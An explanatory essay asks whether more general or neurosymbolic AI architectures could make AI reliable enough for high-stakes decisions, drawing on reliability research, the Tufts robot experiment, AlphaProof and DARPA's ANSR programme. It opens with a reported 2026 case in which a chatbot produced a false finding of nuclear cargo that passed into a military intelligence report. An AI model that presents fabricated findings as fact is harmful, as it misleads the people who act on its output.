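# Whether more general AI architectures would make AI reliable enough for high-stakes decisions

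## What reliability means when a decision is high-stakes

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does its intended job, under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. Most AI systems now in use are based on deep learning, in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers. The errors of these systems are hard to predict, which matters most for high-stakes decisions, where errors are severe and hard to reverse. Such decisions arise in war, intelligence work, medicine, criminal justice and the control of dangerous machinery. Researchers disagree about how to solve this problem. Some want a different or more general architecture (the system's components, how they represent information and how they connect). Others doubt that any architecture would be enough on its own, either because engineers have to demonstrate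 reliability for a whole system in its setting, or because some decisions need human judgement.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a case from the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. According to the Hindustan Times's retelling, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, including its cargo list. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which the military treated as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the error and stopped the operation.

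All of this comes from CNN's unnamed sources. Four of them said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two described the boarding party and the aircraft. The Pentagon did not comment, and neither did Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the underlying intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The retellings also differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined secret signals intelligence with public information. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it a mixture of the two. The difference matters for diagnosis because a chatbot that gathers its own material can make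 mistakes in gathering it as well as in reading it.

Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general examine this and another reported failure. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the material the senators released did not independently establish either one. The story is plausible but unconfirmed. If the sources are right, a false output on one analyst's screen nearly led to an armed boarding before somebody caught it.

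### A claim with three parts

Everything fails sometimes, so neither one wrong answer nor a run of right ones is enough to show whether a system is reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats reliability as a claim that means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. This idea is taken from reliability engineering, the discipline that estimates how often machines break down and why.

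The chatbot's failure in the case of the ship is easy to identify because it named the wrong cargo. Pan and colleagues define failure more broadly. They include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of software tools, even when the final output is correct, and they count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. They also count some non-answers as successes. On their definition, a system behaves reliably when it detects a gap in its evidence and passes the case to a person. If the chatbot had replied that the available intelligence did not settle what the ship carried, Pan and colleagues would have given it credit, although it would have lost marks on a test that rewards only completed answers.

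The operating conditions are the inputs, users, tools and opponents that a reliability claim covers. For a chatbot that reads manifests, these would include the documents' languages, the analysts' training, the databases it can access, and whether shippers might be lying. If a developer truthfully reported excellent results on honest English-language manifests, a commander would learn very little about how the chatbot performs on forged ones.

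Evidence of reliability comes from tests before a system goes into use and from monitoring afterwards, and it can expire. Pan and colleagues hold that it stays valid only while conditions remain materially the same, so a new version of the model, a changed database or even a reworded instruction calls for fresh tests of whatever the change affects. Evidence may have expired in this way in the other failure in the senators' letter, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. A targeting system can work as well as it did when it passed its tests and still pick out the wrong building if the town has changed since its map was made.

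The claim also has to cover the whole system. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have broken. The path from manifest to boarding party also ran through several steps, with a chatbot, an analyst, a second use of AI to write the report, and readers further up who had not seen the raw material. A reliability figure for the chatbot alone would cover only one of those steps. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* makes clear that it is unknown which checks the report went through.

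### Why a good average is not enough

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks developers use to compare AI models, measure capability by the share of tasks a model completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such an average cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

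Systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how easily users can avoid their errors. Suppose two systems read ten types of shipping document, and each gets 80% of its readings right. System A always misreads two of the types and never misreads the other eight, while System B misreads every type one time in five. Once System A's users learn which two types it misreads, they can stop giving it those documents, and it will make no more mistakes. System B's users can't avoid its errors this way, because it may misread any document.

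Severity disappears in an average too. A badly formatted date and a false report of nuclear cargo each count as one error.

A striking failure is no better a guide to reliability than a good average. Pan and colleagues use accounts of incidents to classify causes but decline to derive rates from them, because a rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Nobody has published that number for the ship incident. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, but it is not publicly known whether the analyst used that platform, and most of those prompts surely had nothing to do with cargo. The number of failures is just as uncertain. According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources had seen similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence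 agencies, with no figure given. The incident is evidence that such a failure can get a long way, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

To replace the single average, Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control judge their equipment, and drew out four dimensions of reliability. They then built twelve measures for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by searching files or sending commands to other software. (Across 15 models they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.)

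*Consistency* is the tendency to behave the same way when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. To measure it for outcomes, the researchers run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task with 5 successes in 5 runs scores 1, a task with 4 scores 0.36, and a task with 3 scores 0.04. One failure in five runs therefore lowers the score by almost two thirds, which is harsh but may be about right for anyone who has to act on a single run.

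The formula also gives a score of 1 to a task with 0 successes in 5, because the system fails consistently. System A from the example above would therefore score 1 and System B 0.36, even though their accuracy is the same. Five runs is also a small sample. A system that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed on all five runs about 59% of the time, and will then look flawless. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar steps on each run, which matters to anyone who must audit it afterwards, and whether its costs stay steady.

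*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions aren't normal. It is measured as accuracy under disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. To disturb the agents, the researchers make software tools time out or return errors, change surface features of the environment such as date formats or the order of fields in a database, and reword the instructions without changing their meaning. An agent that handles a request to cancel a subscription but mishandles a request to end a plan has a robustness problem. Such a problem would show up with inputs like a foreign ship's manifest, which has its own layout and its own words for goods.

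*Predictability* concerns whether users can judge from a system's stated confidence when to trust it. It has two components, and a system can have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures are useless for deciding which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues combine both components in a version of the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) over all tasks. This chatbot scores 0.84. An equally accurate one that put 95% on its right answers and 5%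 on its wrong ones would score above 0.99, and an analyst could use the low confidence figures to identify and discard its wrong answers.

Rabanser and colleagues use *safety* in a narrow sense, to mean that damage is limited when things go wrong. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on deleting data, by the average severity of its violations, and subtract the product from 1. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does the gravest kind of harm in the remaining 1% therefore scores 0.99, which looks excellent. For this reason, they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

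The four dimensions are separate from capability, so a system can be highly reliable but not very capable, or the reverse. A pocket calculator, for example, can do very little but is very reliable. Only measurement can show whether reliability tends to rise with capability in practice.

### How small error rates add up

Engineers of dangerous machinery work with error rates far below those of any AI benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. A system that makes one decision an hour and gets 99% of them right makes a mistake about every four days. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the aviation target counts only catastrophic failures, while the 1% error rate counts every mistake.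 Comparing them requires knowing what share of the system's mistakes would be catastrophic, which is unknown for most AI systems.

Long tasks widen the gap. If a task has 100 independent steps and any single error spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the whole task correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and it needs 99.99% per step to succeed 99% of the time.

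That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that their failures are unrelated. In a chain of steps, related failures can even help, because if errors cluster in a few runs, more than 37% of runs are error-free. A system that corrects its own errors also succeeds more often than calculated, while one whose accuracy falls as the task goes on succeeds less often.

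Using one system to check another works less well when both tend to make the same mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss one error in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand. But two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on one model strongly tended to fail together. They add that a stage with no new information only reprocesses the evidence it receives. The second use of AI in the ship case fits that description fairly well. It turned a mistaken finding into a document that looked like ordinary intelligence. Its readers, like everyone, were prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

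### What sets security decisions apart

Aviation reached its standards with advantages that military and intelligence work mostly lacks. Airlines fly similar aircraft on similar routes every day, so even rare faults turn up and investigators can study them. US forces rarely face a decision like whether to board a Chinese ship in wartime on suspicion of nuclear cargo. A clean record over so few cases is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that errs in one case out of twenty has a better than one-in-three chance of getting through twenty cases without a mistake.

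High-stakes decisions can also be targets for deception. A smuggler can write a false manifest, and a hostile intelligence service can plant false signals for an analyst, or an analyst's chatbot, to find. Unlike ice on an aircraft's wing, these adversaries can study the system they want to fool. An error rate measured on ordinary cases no longer predicts how often a system will fail once someone is looking for the cases that cause errors. Rabanser and colleagues study natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so a high score on all four of their dimensions would not show that a system can withstand such attacks. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions among the operating conditions that a reliability claim must state.

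The other difficulty is that feedback can be slow and reveals some kinds of error more than others. A radiologist who suspects a tumour will often have a biopsy result within weeks, but an intelligence officer may wait years to learn the truth about a cargo, or never learn it. Whether an error is discovered also depends on how people acted on it. A false alarm leads to a boarding or a review, which reveals the mistake. If a chatbot wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons parts, nobody would board it, and the mistake might never be discovered. A record of known errors will therefore tend to underrepresent misses, and engineers who use it to improve a system may mainly fix false alarms, which are less dangerous.

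### Three ways to build a system

The dispute over architecture turns mainly on three approaches, each of which would handle a suspicious ship differently.

Narrow deep learning trains a neural network for a single task. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic operations, with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each operation affects the next. To build one that recognises types of ship in satellite images, engineers show it many labelled pictures, compare its output with the correct labels and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They don't specify what a tanker looks like, so the network learns whatever patterns in the pictures reduce the error, some of which may be coincidental. If most tankers in the training pictures lie in bright, shallow water, the brightness of the water may affect the result, and the network may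 then misidentify a tanker in a dark northern port. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it is used on.

A general-purpose model is a large neural network that can attempt many tasks without separate training for each. The best-known kind is the large language model, which most chatbots use. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It writes an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly by chance, which is one reason the same question can bring different answers. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) notes that the answers are fluent and convincing but not necessarily accurate. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.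 Pan and colleagues caution that this reasoning can be unsound, or can differ from the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is right.

In symbolic reasoning, the older tradition, a program applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, as a logic solver or a route planner does. A customs program might contain the rule that if an item is on the export-control list and the buyer has no licence, an officer must inspect the shipment. Anyone can read, dispute or correct that rule. Pan and colleagues note that early expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules, were open in this way. If the rules are sound and the facts are true, the conclusion is certain. But somebody must turn a blurred scan or a deliberately vague manifest into clean symbols before any rule applies, and a forged manifest leads to a false conclusion even when the logic is valid.

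### Three meanings of "more general"

People who call for more general AI as a cure for unreliability may mean AI that is competent at more tasks, performs better under distribution shift, or has a different internal mechanism. These properties are easy to confuse, but a system with one does not necessarily have the others.

A chatbot can do more tasks than a ship classifier, such as translating a manifest, summarising it and writing a report about it. It is still a neural network that learned from examples, so this breadth did not require a new kind of mechanism. Breadth also does not guarantee consistency, since a model that can do all three tasks may still give a different interpretation of the manifest when the analyst rephrases the question.

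A system can perform better under distribution shift without gaining breadth. Engineers could retrain the ship classifier on pictures from many seas, seasons and cameras, and it would then work in the dark northern ports where it had failed before. It would still only classify ships, and its internal workings would be of the same kind.

The customs program has a different internal mechanism, using rules and symbols rather than a neural network. It is also very narrow, and it can't handle a new category of goods that its rules don't cover until somebody adds a rule.

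Performance under shift is the sense of reliability that matters most directly for high-stakes use, because wars and emergencies keep producing cases unlike the training data. Researchers who propose new designs tend to promise it indirectly. Those who want to join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, or to give systems an internal model of how the world changes, propose a new mechanism and expect it to make behaviour steadier in unfamiliar conditions. Those who favour larger general-purpose models expect breadth and scale to do the same. Either group could be wrong, and testing their expectations requires measuring the system under the conditions in which somebody intends to rely on it.

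## The case for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

One new mechanism researchers propose is the hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Its best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised purely neural AI since the 1990s. He and others hold that the two methods have opposite strengths. A neural network can process messy inputs such as photographs and speech, but it handles new cases according to their resemblance to its training examples. It therefore does best on cases that fall between those examples (interpolation) and can fail badly on cases outside their range (extrapolation). An explicit rule can't process a photograph, but it applies to every case that meets its conditions, including new ones.

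In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that neural networks have no built-in mechanism for dealing with conditions unlike those in their training data. They also point out that a network assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, some of which may break a known constraint. For example, a network that recommends drug doses might assign a small probability to a dose above the legal maximum and occasionally recommend it, but a rule can exclude that dose entirely.

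Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, illustrates the wider coverage of rules with the rule that if one thing is bigger than a second, and the second is bigger than a third, then the first is bigger than the third. A network could learn this relation from pictures of block towers or from pairs of handwritten digits. If researchers can then extract the symbolic rule from the network, it will hold for towers of any height and numbers of any size, although the network saw only a limited number of examples. He makes a similar claim about long chains of reasoning. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a system has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then find his mother's name. A network's small errors accumulate over such steps, and an error rate of 1% per step is enough to ruin most 100-step tasks. A solver that applies "A implies B" and then "B implies C"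 adds no error of its own, however long the chain.

Advocates also value rules because people can read and correct them. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle researchers often use to test planning, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) describes a system that learned the rule for a legal move from demonstrations. In words, the rule lets a disc move onto a target if nothing lies on top of either one and the target is larger than the disc. (An empty peg has to count as larger than every disc.) If the size condition were missing, an engineer could see that and add it. Neural networks are much harder to correct. According to *ANSR*, a page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers can do little to repair a faulty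 network except retrain it, which may not remove the fault.

These advocates differ in how much they claim for the approach. D'Avila Garcez writes that AI will need systems that never hallucinate (make things up), and he presents neurosymbolic methods as the way to get them. Belle and Marcus think the approach is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and warn against treating it as a magic solution for trustworthiness.

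### Three ways to build a hybrid

Hybrid designs differ a good deal in what they guarantee. In one design, a neural network turns perceptual input into symbols and a solver reasons about them. At a customs office, for example, the network might read a scanned manifest and list the items, quantities and buyers, and a program would then apply the rule about export licences to that list. *VLC* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) applies this design to reasoning about images. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, names the objects it detects, and a logical circuit then applies the task's rule exactly to those names. Belle and Marcus describe systems that take text as input, in which a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a solver computes the answer.

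Another design builds logic into the network's training. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Engineers can add a second term to the loss that penalises outputs for breaking a rule. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.6 that a traffic light is red and 0.5 that it is green, and the rule is that a light can't be both. If the two outputs are independent, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability of keeping it is 0.7. One common penalty, the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of keeping the rule, here −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. The penalty falls to zero as that probability rises to 1.

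This makes violations rarer but does not prevent them. After training, only the weights remain, and no component of the system checks the outputs against the rule. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may still break a constraint that engineers wrote into its loss.

In the remaining design, a neural model proposes answers and a symbolic checker accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the model tries again, sometimes many thousands of times. If the checker is sound, every answer it accepts satisfies the formal condition, however unreliable the model is. But the model may never find an acceptable answer.

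### The Tufts experiment

The experiment Marcus has emphasized most comes from Tufts University. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid of the first design, with a planner as its solver, to π0, an openly available vision-language-action model. Such a model is a neural network that takes in camera images and written instructions and outputs robot movements. Both systems controlled a simulated robot arm that played the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of discs and marked areas instead of pegs.

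The researchers trained two versions of π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The end-to-end version received a single command, "Play Towers of Hanoi", and had to work out the moves itself. The planner-guided version received the correct moves one at a time and only had to carry them out. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of blocks being stacked, none of them a complete game. It inferred the rules for legal moves from these demonstrations, and a conventional planner used the rules to find a solution. One network located the blocks, and others trained on individual motor skills moved the arm.

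| Share of runs that succeeded | Hybrid | End-to-end π0 | Planner-guided π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in the training data) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The hybrid also used about 80 times less energy in training than the end-to-end version.

Differences in motor skill, rather than symbolic planning, could explain most of the three-block result. A three-block game takes seven moves. If a robot succeeds at each move 87% of the time, independently, it will finish about 38% of games (0.87^7), and at 99% per move it will finish about 93%. Those figures are close to the observed 34% and 95%. The calculation is rough because failures were not independent. The end-to-end version often failed early but usually finished if it got past the first few steps. Still, Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to poor execution,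 such as repeatedly missing a block it was trying to grasp, and the planner-guided version finished no games despite having a perfect plan.

The four-block result is better evidence for Marcus's view. At 87% per move, the end-to-end version should have finished about 12% of the 15-move games, but it finished none. With three blocks, the correct first move is to put the top block on the right, but with four it goes in the middle area. Both versions of π0 still tended to move it to the right, as if they were playing the three-block game, and the planner-guided version did so despite instructions to use the middle. The hybrid's planner applied the same rule to one more block, while π0's learned pattern did not extend to the new case.

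It is unclear how far this result extends beyond the Tower of Hanoi. The experiment used one puzzle, one vision-language-action model and, according to the paper, 50 test episodes per setting, all in simulation. The hybrid had an object detector trained for these blocks and received the blocks' positions relative to the robot's hand, which makes grasping easier. The standard training software for π0 also applied a conversion meant for a different data format, although the researchers report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern. In *Beware of headlines touting impossible AI benefits, analysts warn*, Matthias Scheutz, who led the work, says the team was "targeting a special case" and would never have made the sweeping energy claims in some headlines.

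Other robot studies give mixed evidence. In a pilot for *NS-VLA* (2026), a hybrid completed 57.9% of LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks, when researchers counted from the end of the first elementary action. Two kinds of purely neural model completed 25.0% and 40.9%. Six months later, *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) raised a vision-language-action model from 17.3% to 97.6% on the same set of tasks, without a symbolic planner. The two studies used different conditions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the second result suggests that a neural model's low score on long tasks may not reflect a permanent limit of its design.

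Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* presents the Tufts paper as a vindication of *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, which found that language models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with few discs but failed with more. Marcus writes that vision-language-action models likewise work fine on small versions and fail on larger ones. That doesn't match the results very well, since the better version of π0 failed in two thirds of the three-block games, the smallest that Duggan and colleagues tested. The four-block games support his claim about generalisation, but the Tufts paper doesn't show that weak reasoning caused most of the failures. Marcus does say that the hybrid is purpose-built and that neurosymbolic methods are only a starting point.

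### AlphaProof and the value of an exact checker

Hybrids have produced much stronger results in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which proves statements in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematical problems into Lean, and AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement. It trained on each proof that Lean verified, which made it better at finding later ones. For hard competition problems, it also generated variations of the problem and trained on them until it found a full solution. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the general training set contained 80 million problems.

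AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

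The systems earned full marks on the four problems they solved and gave no solution to the other two. An ordinary language model might well have written plausible but false proofs for these. A system with a checker typically fails by giving no answer, which Pan and colleagues would count as reliable behaviour if the system passed the case to a person.

Researchers have since achieved much more with the same arrangement. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, and another that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. Some systems have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These gains came partly from better neural models, but mathematicians could rely on the checker, rather than the models,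 to confirm that the proofs were correct.

Lean can verify the steps of a proof but not whether the formal statement being proved matches the intended one, so the claim in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that Lean's verification completely eliminates hallucinations is true only of the steps. At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. If they had mistranslated one, Lean could have certified a valid proof of the wrong statement. In mathematics, an expert can compare the original problem with its translation in a few minutes. But nobody knows how to write a formal statement of "this ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme" that a program could check against the world, and proofs about whole systems in physical settings face the same obstacle.

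### DARPA's programme

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme is the most direct attempt to bring hybrid methods into military use. DARPA (2022) argued for combining neural networks with symbolic systems because engineers can give assurances about symbolic systems, but those systems handle real-world uncertainty badly. The agency hypothesises that hybrids will generalise to new situations and also supply evidence for trusting them. It calls a system trustworthy if it withstands disturbances and deliberate attacks, comes with a framework for gathering and analysing safety evidence, and behaves predictably with respect to a specification. This definition is demanding, and it covers adversaries, whom many reliability tests leave out.

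DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced that the agency had chosen research teams. According to the release, as republished by Space War, the work was to have three phases, starting in gaming environments and ending with a live exercise in which an autonomous system would carry out an entire surveillance mission. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was to test the technology independently of the teams that built it.

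DARPA's programme page gives these aims but no results, so outsiders can't yet use it to judge the hypothesis, though individual teams have published some findings. *NEUSIS* (2024) describes a drone system, built with ANSR funding, that searches for a target such as a red sedan while avoiding hazardous areas. In simulation it beat a strong rival on success rate, navigation efficiency and accuracy in locating targets. The rival was also built from separate components, so the comparison doesn't show whether a hybrid is more reliable than a single large network. It also doesn't show whether either would work reliably against an opponent trying to deceive it.

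### When the symbols are wrong

A solver's conclusions depend on the accuracy of the symbols it receives. Suppose a rule depends on ten objects in a scene, and a network identifies each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. All ten will be right only about 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), so in almost a fifth of scenes the solver will reason from at least one false fact. To get all ten right 98% of the time, the network would need about 99.8% accuracy on each object.

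*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) reports this problem in a system that helps drones choose a landing site. A network divides the camera image into regions, and a rule engine judges which are safe. The system was more robust than small purely neural systems across 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials run on real onboard hardware. Its main limitation was that mistakes in dividing up the image put false statements into the rule engine. For example, if the network labels a pond as grass, a sound rule that permits landing on flat grass can send the drone into the water.

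Not every perception error affects the conclusion. A misidentified tree on the far side of a field, for example, may not matter. Some hybrids pass probabilities to the reasoning stage instead of treating each label as certain, so a doubtful label leads to a doubtful conclusion. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Rules can also expose impossible combinations, such as a boat in the middle of a car park, and prompt another look. A purely neural system has to interpret the same image, so perception errors are not a reason to prefer one. But adding a solver can't make a system more reliable than its perception allows.

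Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed that a hybrid that learns its symbols from whether its final answers are correct can reach high accuracy with concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. They call this a reasoning shortcut. Their example is a self-driving car with a network that detects pedestrians and red lights and a rule to stop for either. If training tells the network only whether stopping was correct, it can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops every time it should, and its accuracy on the training set is perfect.

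The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network with another rule, for example in an ambulance that may go through red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. If a pedestrian steps out and the network reports a red light, the ambulance will continue even though the rule is correct.

A network can learn a shortcut when it is trained to recognise handwritten digits but is told only their sums. Given a 2 and a 3 with a total of 5, it can mistake each digit for the other and still get the total right. An example with two 2s and a total of 4 removes the confusion, because reading each 2 as a 3 would give 6. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, in which exchanging some concepts leaves every rule satisfied. It also constructs a case in which the rules tell the concepts apart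 by a natural test but a shortcut survives, because the concepts are mixed up in a longer cycle, with one standing in for a second, the second for a third, and so on back to the first.

Researchers have tried several remedies, including requiring the network to reconstruct the original image from its concepts, in the hope that wrong concepts would make this impossible. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that a system can pass this test and still have learned a shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a shortcut as any mapping that changes at least one true concept into something else while the final answers stay as good as possible. Tests of final answers on familiar tasks therefore won't reveal a shortcut. Engineers have to test the concepts themselves, which usually means paying people to label them.

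Reasoning shortcuts weaken the claim that people can inspect a hybrid. A rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian" can be easy to read even when the network that feeds it applies the symbol "pedestrian" to the wrong things, and an inspector would reasonably assume that the symbol refers to pedestrians. Belle and Marcus accept that this is a real concern today and hope that future hybrids will handle it.

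### Writing rules for open situations

Even if perception were perfect, someone or something would have to supply the rules. Belle and Marcus say early symbolic AI struggled with this because in almost every application nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, and because few statements about the world are true without exception. For example, a rule that treats a ship as suspicious if its tracking transponder goes off would also flag crews hiding from pirates and ships whose transponders have broken. Each exception needs another rule, which has exceptions of its own. Some important terms, such as "hostile intent", have no agreed definition. Belle and Marcus add that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

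One way to avoid writing rules by hand is to learn them from data. A critic quoted in *Beware of headlines touting impossible AI benefits, analysts warn* objected that somebody still had to write all the rules for the Tufts robot, and Scheutz replied that the system learns them from demonstrations along with its motor skills. He is right about that robot, although people labeled the demonstrations, and its task, the Tower of Hanoi, has only one kind of move. D'Avila Garcez proposes extracting rules from a trained network, letting experts question the rules, and retraining the network with what the experts learn. He calls extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for networks as large as today's language models.

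Learned rules can also be false. D'Avila Garcez measures the quality of an extracted rule by its fidelity, or how closely it matches the network's behaviour. If the network is mistaken, a rule that 
matches it closely will be mistaken too, and will be wrong in every case it covers, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. He accepts that rules can conflict with the data and that engineers will then have to revise the rules. A false rule at least fails in the same way each time, so people can find and avoid its errors, as with the document reader that always misread the same two types of manifest.

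Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the most influential objection to building human knowledge into AI systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers had repeatedly put their own understanding of a subject into their programs, made progress for a while, and then lost to general methods that could use more computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If the pattern holds, larger learned systems will eventually overtake any rules engineers write about cargo or drug doses.

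Supporters of hybrids have several replies, of varying strength. D'Avila Garcez says that scaling has failed, because language models still hallucinated three years after the release of ChatGPT. This is a weak argument, since hallucinations can persist and still become much rarer. Belle and Marcus point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which owes part of its success to geometrical knowledge built into its design. The success of AlphaProof fits *The Bitter Lesson* about as well as it fits the case for hybrids. AlphaProof relies heavily on search and learning, the two methods that Sutton said benefit most from extra computing power, and although people gave it an exact checker, they did not teach it their favourite ways of solving problems.

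A better reply is that Sutton's history concerns performance rather than reliability. Go programs surpassed the best human players, but people later found strange strategies that beat them. Even if a large network learns to recommend excellent doses, a hospital may still want a fixed rule that blocks a lethal one, because the rule takes almost no effort to add and the hospital can verify it in advance. Writing a few hard limits is much easier than writing down everything a good doctor knows.

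### Are today's language models already hybrids?

Many language models now write and run computer code, look up facts in databases and call mathematical software. Belle and Marcus count the use of symbolic tools such as code interpreters as another neurosymbolic approach, and they complain that people credit the neural network for reasoning that the symbolic tool makes possible. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. D'Avila Garcez accepts that a system is neurosymbolic when it generates programs and combines them with symbolic manipulation, but not merely because its inputs and outputs are symbols. He also worries about such systems executing code whose consequences nobody has formally defined.

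Other systems are just as hard to classify. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), general-purpose models controlled a robot using a scene graph, an explicit record of the objects present and how they relate. The robot completed the Tower of Hanoi in several trials. Supporters of hybrids could credit the scene graph, while supporters of larger models could credit the models that planned the moves.

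Marcus's argument depends on how broadly "hybrid" is defined. If every model that calls a tool is a hybrid, then hybrids are already in everyday use, and they still make serious mistakes. Marcus says this of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which he finds impressive but doesn't trust. If the definition is narrower, he can still claim that most of the industry has neglected hybrids, but he can't count the successes of tool-calling models as evidence for hybrids.

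It seems more useful to ask whether the symbolic component can stop a wrong answer. A Python interpreter runs any valid program a model writes. If the program is based on a misreading of the question, the interpreter will correctly calculate the wrong quantity. Belle and Marcus report a similar weakness in models with mathematical tools, which often lack the common sense to turn a word problem into the right calculation. Lean, by contrast, rejects an invalid proof regardless of the model's confidence.

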